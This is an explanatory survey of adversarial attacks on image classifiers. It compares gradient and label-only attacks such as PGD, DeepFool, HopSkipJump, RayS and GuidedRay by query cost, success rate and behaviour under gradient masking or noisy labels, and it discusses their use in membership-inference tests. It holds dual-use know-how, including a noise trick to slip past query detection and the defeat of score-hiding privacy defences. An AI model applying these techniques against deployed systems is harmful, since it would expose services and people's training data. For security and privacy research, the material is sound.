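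With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the original network was 38.0% accurate under one-step FGSM but only 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The gap shrank from 38 percentage points to four because recomputing the gradient adds little on a nearly linear model.

Flat boundaries should also suit decision-based attacks, since many estimate the boundary's normal at one point and assume it changes little nearby. In *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 image network with an adversarially trained one. DeepFool's perturbations were about 17 times as long on the adversarially trained network (3.618 against 0.209). The increase was smaller for the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, and smallest when these attacks had few queries.

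Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects less well against decision-based attacks because these attacks benefit from the flatter boundary. But a smaller ratio doesn't prove that flatness is the cause. A decision-based attack starts far from the original image, and after only a few queries it is still far away on either network. If it started at a distance of 30 on both networks and made no progress, the ratio would be 1 whatever the shape of the boundary. With more queries, the ratio moves towards the true ratio of boundary distances, which matches the increase they observed.

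Their comparison of GeoDA and HopSkipJump is better evidence. The two attacks produced perturbations of almost the same length on the ordinary network, but GeoDA's were much shorter on the adversarially trained one with the same number of queries. GeoDA's explicit reliance on a flat boundary would explain why the ranking changed, while unfinished searches alone would not. DeepFool also benefits from flatness, and its median number of steps fell from four to two.

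How much an attack benefits probably depends on how it samples the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that ordinary and adversarially trained networks differed less in curvature in random subspaces than in those found by an attack. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal from random directions, so it may benefit less than the overall drop in curvature suggests.

### Do different attacks find the same direction?

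For a linear model, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary runs straight along the gradient, so every minimum-norm L2 attack has the same correct solution. *Not So Robust After All* (2023) describes DeepFool as an orthogonal projection onto this boundary. If the boundary is curved, DeepFool and HopSkipJump can end at different points.

The norm also affects direction. FGSM's signed step was only eight degrees from the gradient in the two-pixel example, but the angle is usually larger with thousands of pixels. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, the cosine similarity between the gradient and its signs is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. A gradient dominated by a few large entries would have a lower similarity to its signs.

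*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) compared the directions of perturbations from three gradient attacks: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the basic iterative method, which is close to PGD without a random start. The comparison used 200 photographs and one ResNet-50, and covered only the part of each perturbation over the main object. The average cosine similarities between attacks were 0.13 to 0.31, or angles of roughly 72 to 82 degrees. Unrelated directions would have a similarity close to zero, so the perturbations shared some structure, but not much.

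These figures include the comparison between DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. Both attacks use gradients and normally minimise the L2 norm, so neither model access nor the type of problem explains why their perturbations differ. A more likely reason is that many directions lead to the decision boundary at similar distances, and the two algorithms find different ones.

The agreement increased when Menn and colleagues averaged each attack's perturbations over 270 networks. The similarities rose to between 0.40 and 0.58, and adding slightly noisy copies of each image raised them to between 0.43 and 0.64. The averaged perturbations also showed recognisable outlines of the original objects. People shown only the averaged patterns from the basic iterative method chose the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Much of the disagreement on a single network therefore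 seems to be specific to that network, while the part that remains after averaging relates to the object in the image. (This bears on whether perturbations carry over between models, which a later section covers.)

The study found similar outlines with the Square Attack, which tries random square patches, and with an attack that changes single pixels. But both attacks use class scores, and the cosine comparison covered only the gradient attacks. So the study doesn't show how closely a perturbation from HopSkipJump or the Boundary Attack matches one from DeepFool on the same network.

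For label-only attacks like RayS, the evidence on direction is mostly theoretical. These attacks often need to match only some of the gradient's signs. Liu and colleagues cite results from a score-based attack in which matching the signs of the top 20 to 30% of gradient entries was enough for success rates above 70%. Two attacks can therefore both change the label even if their perturbations have opposite signs at most pixels.

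### Can a classifier tell which attack made a perturbation?

*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether attacks leave consistent patterns that a network can learn. The network had to classify CIFAR-10 images as clean or as altered by PGD, DeepFool, either of two versions of Carlini-Wagner, or an attack confined to a small patch. Given only the altered images, it was right 57.5% of the time. When it also received the perturbations, its accuracy rose to 94.2%. Most of the errors then involved the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, which it identified correctly 71.6% of the time.

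In practice, only the perturbed image is available, so Souri and colleagues trained another network to estimate the perturbation. With these estimates, accuracy was again 94.2% on CIFAR-10, and 85.5% on a more varied set of images.

They also found that DeepFool mainly caused unusual responses in the early layers of the attacked network, while PGD, the patch attack and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner mainly caused them in the final layers. DeepFool and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner are both minimum-norm gradient attacks, so attacks of the same type again had different effects.

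High accuracy in telling attacks apart doesn't necessarily mean that they exploit different features of the model. PGD, for example, tends to leave many perturbation values at exactly ±ε, which a classifier can detect without any information about the network under attack. Souri and colleagues also varied the norms and budgets between attacks, so perturbation size alone could identify some of them. None of their five attacks was decision-based.

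Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) compare white-box and black-box attacks more closely in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. They ran PGD, which is white-box, and the Square Attack, which is black-box, against the same network with the same norm and four budgets. FGSM, an L2 version of PGD and a patch attack brought the total to 17 combinations of attack and budget. A classifier identified the right combination from the perturbation 99.4% of the time, so it must have distinguished PGD from the Square Attack almost perfectly. Its accuracy was 54.8% when it was given only the altered images.

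Yet PGD and the Square Attack tended to produce the same wrong labels. Nicholson and Emanuele plotted the labels for each original class and found similar distributions for both attacks at every budget. They suggest that the wrong label depends mostly on the attacked model's decision boundaries. An application that uses only the new label might therefore give similar results with either attack, even though the perturbations look quite different.

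*PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 180,000 altered images from 13 attacks on three networks. Five of the attacks formed a decision-based group. The paper's system estimated the perturbation from the altered image and then identified the attack, with an accuracy of 80.1%. It identified most of the decision-based group very reliably, but four of the five methods in that group were random noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and reduced contrast. These four methods don't use labels to search for a direction, so they unsurprisingly look different from PGD.

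The fifth method, the Boundary Attack, was the only one of the five that searches along the decision boundary. Its examples overlapped the most with those of other attacks. Ambati and colleagues attribute this to its random walk, which doesn't always leave a specific pattern. Their system also confused DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and NewtonFool with one another, all gradient attacks that make very small changes.

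Perturbation size seems to account for part of these results. The system's accuracy on FGSM rose from 74.9% to 94.5% as the perturbation budget increased from 2 to 16 on the 255-step colour scale. Attacks that make the smallest changes leave the least to identify, whether or not they use gradients.

Researchers have also looked for patterns in the frequency domain, which separates coarse variation across an image from fine detail. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) studied AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that includes versions of PGD, FAB and the Square Attack. The perturbations appeared in different, randomly placed parts of the image but produced strong signals at particular frequencies.

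Those frequencies depend on the model as well as the attack. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) ran PGD with the same budget on ordinary and adversarially trained networks and found clearly different frequency patterns. It argues that white-box attacks adapt to the frequencies the model is sensitive to. A fair comparison of attacks therefore has to use the same model.

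Neither AutoAttack nor PGD works from labels alone, so these results don't show how the frequencies of label-only attacks compare. The design of some label-only attacks suggests that their frequencies would depend on the query budget. For instance, if RayS stops early, it has flipped only large blocks of pixels, so its perturbation is mostly low-frequency.

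## What does each attack cost, and how often does it succeed?

Gradient attacks usually need far fewer runs of the model than decision-based attacks, although the gap has narrowed since 2017. The comparison depends on how researchers count runs and define success, and it can change completely if the model's gradients vanish or its answers are random.

### Counting gradients and counting labels

A forward pass runs an input through the network to produce a prediction. A backward pass then works back through the same calculation to produce a gradient. Gradient attacks use both, while decision-based attacks use only forward passes, one per query.

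Brendel and colleagues counted the average number of passes per image for three attacks on a ResNet-50, using images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, because it computes gradients for several classes at each step. Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million forward passes.

No fixed number of label queries is equivalent to one gradient computation. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass gives 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value, while one label query near the decision boundary gives a single yes-or-no answer.

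Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive a formula that allows a rough conversion for HopSkipJump. Suppose the attack queries n random directions from a point on the boundary of a model with d input values. The cosine similarity between its estimate of the boundary's normal and the true normal is then about

1 / √(1 + π(d − 1) / (2n))

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so HopSkipJump's first 100 labels give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.14. Reaching 0.5 takes about 1,600 labels, and reaching 0.9 takes about 20,600. For the larger ImageNet photograph, even 0.5 takes about 79,000. The number of labels that could replace one gradient therefore depends on the image size and the accuracy required. HopSkipJump can make progress with much poorer estimates, so it doesn't need that many labels for each step.

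Someone who has the model needs only computing time to attack it, and HopSkipJump can send most of its queries in parallel batches. Someone who attacks an online service may face a fee for each query, a rate limit or a system that looks for long runs of similar images. Liu and colleagues tested one such system, Blacklight. It detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after about nine, five and two queries respectively. Their own method, DPAttack, avoided detection when they added random noise to its queries.

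### The cost of attacking a whole dataset

An ownership test may need only about 100 inputs, but a membership test on every CIFAR-10 training image would need 50,000. The table below multiplies Brendel and colleagues' counts by these numbers and adds HopSkipJump with a budget of 10,000 queries per input.

| Attack | Passes per input | 100 inputs | 50,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 44 | 4,400 | 2.2 million |
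| HopSkipJump | 10,000 | 1 million | 500 million |
| Carlini-Wagner | 32,000 | 3.2 million | 1.6 billion |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 million | 120 million | 60 billion |

Carlini-Wagner uses more passes than HopSkipJump here, so access to gradients doesn't guarantee a cheap attack. (The counts come from ImageNet, and smaller images may need fewer passes.)

Rate limits matter more for an attack on 50,000 inputs than for one on 100. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, HopSkipJump would take about nine hours for 100 inputs and 193 days for 50,000. The Boundary Attack would take 63 years for 50,000.

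### What counts as a success

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an adversarial example, so they always return one, even if it is only the random noise they started from. To calculate a meaningful success rate, researchers set a maximum perturbation size and count the examples within it. PGD searches only within a fixed perturbation budget, so it can fail to find an adversarial example.

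In the earlier two-input example, HopSkipJump's first round ended 1.048 from the original, which would count as a success with a threshold of 1.05 but not 1.04.

For the L2 norm, Xu and colleagues use a threshold of √(0.001d), where d is the number of colour values in the image. This is 1.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.3 for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. If the attack spreads the perturbation evenly, each colour value can change by about 8/255, which is a common L-infinity budget. But the L2 threshold also permits much larger changes to a few pixels.

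An attack's success rate also depends on which inputs are attacked. Many researchers attack only images the model classifies correctly, since a misclassified image would count as a success without any perturbation. Chen and colleagues convert this success rate to accuracy under attack by multiplying the model's original accuracy by the share of attacks that fail. If a model is 90% accurate and an untargeted attack succeeds on 80% of the correctly classified images, its accuracy under attack is 18%.

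Average query counts can be misleading because they often leave out failed attacks. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with a version of Bounce, an attack that estimates the boundary's normal from labels. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Bounce used a median of 8 and DPAttack a median of 36, but Bounce succeeded on only 22.0% of images, compared with 97.5% for DPAttack. Harder images raised DPAttack's median, but most of them weren't counted in Bounce's median because Bounce failed on them.

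A better measure is the number of queries an attack needs to succeed on a fixed share of all inputs. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports this alongside the usual averages. In its targeted tests on CIFAR-10, the RayS and GuidedRay attacks averaged almost the same number of queries among successful runs, 1,664 and 1,628. But to succeed on 20% of all images, RayS needed 1,329 queries and GuidedRay needed 640.

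*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks and argues that success rates from different papers are comparable only when the attackers have the same access and constraints.

### The first label-only attacks: 2017 to 2019

With enough queries, the Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those from gradient attacks. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its median L2 perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and 33% shorter than Carlini-Wagner's. (Brendel and colleagues report squared lengths, and these percentages compare the square roots.) On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was slightly shorter than both.

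Most of the improvement came early. In one example, the typical change to a colour value was about 23/255 after 1,053 queries, 2.2/255 after 5,601 and 0.3/255 after 200,667. The attack did less well on two commercial models from Clarifai, where most of the perturbations changed colour values by roughly 8/255 to 25/255.

HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries. The table shows the median L2 perturbations that Chen and colleagues reported after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries. They attacked a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

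| Dataset and goal | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 2.78 / 2.34 / 0.27 | 0.56 / 0.21 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 7.83 / 5.91 / 0.59 | 2.53 / 0.41 / 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 87.49 / 82.91 / 40.92 | 71.99 / 38.79 / 10.95 |

The advantage was largest with few queries. On CIFAR-10, the two attacks' untargeted perturbations differed in size by a factor of eleven after 5,000 queries but only two after 20,000. How much the choice of attack changes the results of an application that compares boundary distances could therefore depend on the query budget.

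Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained difficult for HopSkipJump. Its median perturbation was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries, while Carlini-Wagner's average was 0.96. Chen and colleagues note that untargeted HopSkipJump came close to Carlini-Wagner's targeted figure after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but untargeted attacks are easier. In a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched targeted Carlini-Wagner after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

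### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks use fewer queries by searching in more promising places. Xu and colleagues tested ray-search attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception-v4, an image network with 299-by-299-pixel inputs. The table shows the mean L2 perturbation.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
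| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse directions only | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

ARS-OPT's momentum gave it no advantage over HopSkipJump after 2,000 queries. The large early gains came from limiting the search to coarse patterns or from using surrogate models' gradients. Surrogates helped most with untargeted attacks, while coarse patterns gave the best targeted result in the table.

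Surrogates also raised the success rate substantially on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries and the L2 threshold given above, ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% of images, while PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 78.8%.

Untargeted L-infinity attacks can now succeed within a few dozen queries. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. Within 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 55.0% of images, ADBA on 22.5% and RayS on 16.5%. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5%, 93.5% and 89.5%, and all three reached 100% within 5,000.

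These attacks can stop as soon as the perturbation is small enough. DPAttack's successful runs averaged 131 queries under the 1,000-query limit, so attacking 50,000 similar images would take about 7.6 million queries, including those used in failed runs, compared with 50 million if every run used all 1,000. But an application that needs each image's distance to the decision boundary would have to keep searching after the first success.

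In targeted L-infinity attacks, most directions never reach the target class. Yuan and colleagues built directions from the signs of the difference between the original image and a second image. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target class when the second image came from that class, compared with 0.5% when it came from another class.

GuidedRay therefore starts with an image of the target class and creates rotated, cropped, recoloured or noisy versions of it. It uses one query to test the direction from each version, then uses RayS's search to improve the first direction that works. The table shows success rates within 5,000 queries on 1,000 images per dataset. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

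| Dataset and model | L-infinity limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | Bounce | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 51.8% | 38.9% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 16.6% | 3.0% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 35.5% | 0% | 29.0% | 40.2% |

RayS was at a disadvantage because it didn't receive an image of the target class. Even the best of these attacks failed on most ImageNet photographs, although the limit of 51/255 allowed conspicuous changes. Giving GuidedRay 30 images of the target class instead of one raised its ImageNet success rate to 77.4%. GuidedRay succeeded only 5.7% of the time on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with one target image and a limit of 0.03.

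HopSkipJump's results vary widely with the set-up. On ImageNet, its untargeted attacks had a median L2 perturbation of 2.30 after 5,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' tests, but a mean of 11.65 after 10,000 queries in Xu and colleagues' tests. The two groups also used different networks and image sizes.

Reported results for HopSkipJump also conflict, and this discrepancy is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues report a 21.0% success rate on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report a median perturbation of 0.017 for the same dataset, type of network and number of queries, which implies that the attack succeeds within the 0.05 limit on more than half of the images. Differences in implementation or settings could explain the gap, so the 21.0% figure is weak evidence about HopSkipJump itself.

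### When gradients vanish

Some models have gradients that are useless to an attacker even though their decision boundaries are close to the data. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then removes the division after training. The logits reaching the softmax are then T times larger, so the class scores become almost exactly 0 or 1.

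This is the same weakness PGD has. Larger logits shrink the gradient of the cross-entropy loss without moving the decision boundary. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the score of the correct class. If the correct logit leads by 4, then 1 − p is 0.018. If T is 20, removing the division by T increases the lead to 80, and 1 − p falls to about 10⁻³⁵. Standard 32-bit arithmetic then rounds p to 1, so the gradient is zero.

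Defensive distillation initially appeared to reduce the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. When Brendel and colleagues tested distilled networks, FGSM failed, but the Boundary Attack, which never uses the loss, still found small perturbations. The median perturbation length was 8% greater than on ordinary networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 52% greater for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase suggests that distillation may have had some effect on that dataset, though far less than FGSM's failure implied.

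With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump also succeeded against a distilled MNIST model on 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Chen and colleagues report that the attack worked even on a model that had no usable gradients because it converted each pixel to black or white and classified the result with a set of decision trees.

Gradient attacks can sometimes avoid masking by using a different loss. Carlini-Wagner uses logits instead of class scores, and it performed about as well as HopSkipJump on the distilled model. So white-box access may still be useful when masking makes attacks with a particular loss fail.

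If an application uses a gradient attack to measure distance to the decision boundary, vanishing gradients can make the attack overestimate that distance. Running a label-only attack on a few of the same inputs can reveal this. If it finds much shorter perturbations, the gradient attack's distances are unreliable.

### When the answers are noisy

Decision-based attacks work less well when a model's answers are random. A model may label the same image differently each time because it randomly crops its inputs, adds noise to them or switches off some of its units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues simulated a simple case by randomly changing a share of the labels an MNIST model returned, then measured the median L2 perturbation divided by √d.

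| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

HopSkipJump's binary search is especially sensitive to wrong answers. Each answer rules out half of the remaining line, so one early mistake can rule out the half that contains the boundary. A search on an MNIST image takes about 15 steps, so if each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake per search is about 54%. The attack repeats this search every round.

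Label errors affect the estimate of the boundary's normal less because it averages many labels. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, a 5% error rate increases the number of labels needed for the same accuracy by only about 23%, provided the starting point is still on the boundary.

PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that allows for wrong answers. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between the two images. The attack keeps a range of possible positions, slopes and noise levels for this curve, and updates their probabilities after every answer. It chooses each query to gain as much information as possible, and stops when more searching would use more queries than it would save in the next step.

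The attack then uses its estimate of the noise to calculate how many labels it needs to approximate the normal. It also samples further from the boundary than HopSkipJump, because labels very close to the boundary can be almost random.

PopSkipJump used about a third more queries than HopSkipJump when 5% of labels were changed. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump may need a million queries for one image. Repeating each HopSkipJump query and taking a majority vote was much less efficient than PopSkipJump, partly because HopSkipJump samples so close to the decision boundary.

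Chen and colleagues had better results with HopSkipJump on a randomised defence, which classified each image by a majority vote over random points around it. The search became unstable, so they stopped it earlier, at a coarser precision. HopSkipJump then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images with 2,000 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.3. The vote probably explains the difference from the later results, since it keeps labels consistent except near the boundary, whereas random label changes can cause errors in the search anywhere.

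Noise also makes success harder to define, because the model will sometimes mislabel an unchanged image and an attack can appear to succeed without doing anything. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoid this by measuring the distance, along the attack's direction, to the point where the model's underlying probabilities for the original and adversarial labels are equal. Random variation in the model's answers doesn't change this distance.

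## Does the attack change what a membership test finds?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can itself be private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients react to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train it also learns that the person has cancer.

A membership test based on distance to the decision boundary is about equally accurate on average whether HopSkipJump or a gradient attack measures the distance. The choice of attack matters more when the tester can make only a few queries, compares distances from different models, or must rarely mistake non-members for members.

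### Why distance reveals membership

Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a model is usually more confident about them than about similar new ones. In a two-class linear model, confidence and distance contain the same information. If the score for "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), the L2 distance to the boundary is

ln(score / (1 − score)) / ‖w‖₂

In the earlier example, f is 5 at (2, 1), which gives a score of 0.993 and a distance of 1. Where f is 2.5, the score is 0.924 and the distance is 0.5. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected deep networks to behave in roughly the same way. Li and Zhang (2020) proposed a similar test in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, reasoning that a model's label is harder to change when the model is confident.

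The test estimates a record's distance to the decision boundary and classifies the record as a member if the distance exceeds a threshold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues choose the threshold by training a shadow model, a stand-in whose training records they know. Misclassified records get a distance of zero, so they always count as non-members.

That last rule is already a simple membership test, known as the gap attack: call every correctly classified record a member and every misclassified one a non-member. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

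½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

The gap attack reaches 70% accuracy on a model with 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy. It uses one query and no perturbation, so the choice of adversarial attack can affect only the additional accuracy gained by measuring distance to the decision boundary.

### HopSkipJump against Carlini-Wagner

Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran their main image tests on a small network with four convolutional layers and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on subsets of each dataset, partly to control how much it overfitted, and tested it on equal numbers of members and non-members. They allowed HopSkipJump 2,500 queries per image. The table shows the share of correct membership guesses.

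| Test | CIFAR-100, 30,000 training images | MNIST, 1,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| Labels of shifted or rotated copies | 84.6% | 53.9% |
| Class scores | 88.1% | 55.7% |
| Boundary distance | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| Boundary distance and shifted copies | 89.2% | 58.7% |

Membership tests based on boundary distance were as accurate as those based on class scores on CIFAR-100 and slightly more accurate on MNIST. But on CIFAR-100, the distances added only 4.5 percentage points to the gap attack's accuracy.

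To see whether better access to the model would help, the researchers also measured distances with Carlini-Wagner, using a network trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. HopSkipJump matched Carlini-Wagner's membership accuracy after about 2,500 label queries per image. At the prices the researchers quote, this costs about $0.25 per image, or $12,500 for 50,000 images.

With fewer than 300 queries, random noise worked better than HopSkipJump. The noise test adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and counts how many keep the correct label. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance m from the image, and the noise has standard deviation s in every dimension, each copy keeps its label with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability rises with m, so the test ranks images by their distance from the boundary without finding the nearest boundary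 point.

With s = 1, the two points in the example would keep their labels 84% and 69% of the time. Testing a hundred noisy copies of each would rank the two points correctly about 99% of the time. After so few queries, HopSkipJump still greatly overestimates the distances, but with more queries it outperforms the noise test.

Noise also works on data other than images. With 10,000 queries per record, it reached 87.4% on shopping records, compared with 86.1% for class scores, and 80.3% on hospital records, compared with 84.0%.

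Later researchers have relied on HopSkipJump matching Carlini-Wagner. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) used only HopSkipJump for its distance tests, on the grounds that the two attacks become equally accurate as queries increase. One comparison on a small, heavily overfitted network is weak evidence for that.

### Why hiding the scores doesn't help

Some defences try to prevent membership inference by altering the class scores. MemGuard, for example, adds noise to the scores but never changes which class has the highest one. The predicted labels and the decision boundary therefore stay the same, so a label-only attack gets the same answers as it would without the defence.

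On MNIST, the MemGuard defence reduced the accuracy of the score-based test from 55.7% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, while the boundary-distance test stayed at 57.8%. On a dataset of people's locations, the score-based test fell from 92.6% to 50.0%, while the noise test stayed at 89.2%. Someone who ran only the score-based test would wrongly conclude that the defence worked.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that leakage fell with strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and with differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one record. Both methods made the model less accurate.

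The kind of perturbation can also change whether a training method appears to protect privacy. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on shifted copies of its images, the network's test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the boundary-distance test became less accurate, which on its own would suggest that the training method protects privacy. But the test that checks the labels of shifted copies became more accurate, because the network had learned to recognise those copies too.

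### Gradient attacks as distance estimators

A fixed-budget attack can be a poor measure of distance because it tends to use its full budget. If every perturbation has the same length, the lengths can't be used to tell members from non-members.

In *Leveraging Adversarial Examples to Quantify Membership Information Leakage*, Del Grosso, Jalalzai and colleagues (2022) base a membership test on Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They set a very large budget and argue that the attack still tends to find roughly the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In their tests, training images tended to need larger perturbations than other images. They describe the perturbation's size as the distance to a confidently misclassified example, not to the decision boundary.

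Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, checked how far such perturbations overshoot the decision boundary. They generated perturbations for CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, which includes Auto-PGD, and with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation. They then added only a fraction of each perturbation to its image. The same fraction changed the network's label more often with AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's full perturbations went further past the boundary than necessary. The researchers therefore prefer FAB.

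This comparison covers the perturbations but not the membership results, and a precise distance doesn't guarantee a good membership test. With FAB, distance barely separated members from non-members on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, with an AUC of 0.54. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers raised the AUC slightly, to 0.59, by adding up the changes in the highest class score along the path from the image to its adversarial example.

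Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare label-only and white-box access more broadly in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*. They trained four types of network on each of three image datasets and tested 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members at a time. The table shows the AUC of the distance test, first with HopSkipJump (label-only) and then with PGD (white-box).

| Network | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
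|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.861 / 0.884 | 0.728 / 0.755 | 0.615 / 0.603 |
| ResNeXt | 0.695 / 0.662 | 0.704 / 0.742 | 0.708 / 0.684 |
| VGG | 0.633 / 0.647 | 0.665 / 0.659 | 0.638 / 0.597 |
| DenseNet | 0.697 / 0.664 | 0.697 / 0.757 | 0.824 / 0.818 |

HopSkipJump did better on seven of the twelve networks and PGD on five, and their averages were almost identical. On individual networks, however, they differed by up to 0.06. That is large enough to change which network looks more private. On CIFAR-10, DenseNet had a lower AUC than ResNet with HopSkipJump but a slightly higher one with PGD. (HopSkipJump minimised the L2 norm and PGD had an L-infinity budget, so access isn't the only difference.)

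Xue and colleagues also tried counting an attack's iterations instead of measuring distance. For PGD, this count is a rough measure of L-infinity distance. Counting iterations raised PGD's AUC on eleven of the twelve networks, with an increase from 0.884 to 0.961 for ResNet on CIFAR-100. With HopSkipJump, it changed the AUC by at most 0.03. The result of a membership test can therefore depend as much on what the tester records from an attack as on which attack the tester uses.

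### When HopSkipJump misses the nearest boundary

An untargeted HopSkipJump search often ends at the boundary with the class of its random starting image, even if the boundary with another class is closer.

Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran the attack ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images per dataset. The distances were unstable (their standard deviation was at least a tenth of their mean) for 64 CIFAR-10 images and 118 CIFAR-100 images. When all ten runs ended in the same class, the distance was almost always stable.

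Xu's solution, multi-targeted HopSkipJump, starts a separate search from an image of each class. It regularly drops the classes with the longest distances until one search is left. This takes much less work than running every search to the end.

Xu then counted how many distances came within 10% of the shortest one that any version of the attack had found. Multi-targeted HopSkipJump achieved this for 199 of 200 CIFAR-10 images, while the untargeted version missed it for 93. (The paper's abstract says that the untargeted version fails on more than half of samples, which is slightly higher than this count.)

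But correcting these errors hardly improved the membership test. Its AUC rose from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100. Xu had removed all misclassified images, so the gap attack couldn't have masked the difference. Removing those images changed the AUC far more than correcting the errors did, lowering it from 0.698 to 0.629 on CIFAR-10.

HopSkipJump also works less well on ensembles, which average the scores of several networks. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, combined up to ten copies of a network, each trained from a different random start. As they added networks, HopSkipJump became worse at finding adversarial examples within a fixed number of iterations, but the AUC of the distance test didn't change significantly.

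Here the choice of test affects whether ensembling appears to increase privacy leakage, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Tests based on class scores became more accurate as the ensemble grew. A label-only test that counts label changes under random perturbations became less accurate, and was often worse than the gap attack. The HopSkipJump result suggests that ensembling leaves boundary-based leakage unchanged, but this is weak evidence because more iterations or a stronger attack might change the result, as Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge.

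### Ranking errors and scale errors

An attack can get distances wrong by multiplying them all by the same factor (a scale error) or by putting some images in the wrong order (a ranking error).

A scale error alone doesn't change AUC, which depends only on the order of the distances. It doesn't change accuracy either if the tester chooses the threshold using the same attack on a similar model. If HopSkipJump overestimates every distance by 20%, the threshold also rises by 20%.

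Ranking errors often reduce AUC only slightly, because images already differ so much in how hard they are to classify. For example, if the distances of members and non-members follow two normal distributions of equal width with an AUC of 0.638, adding independent errors with half the standard deviation of the original distances reduces the AUC only to 0.624. Errors with the same standard deviation as the distances reduce it to 0.60. This would explain why Xu's correction made so little difference.

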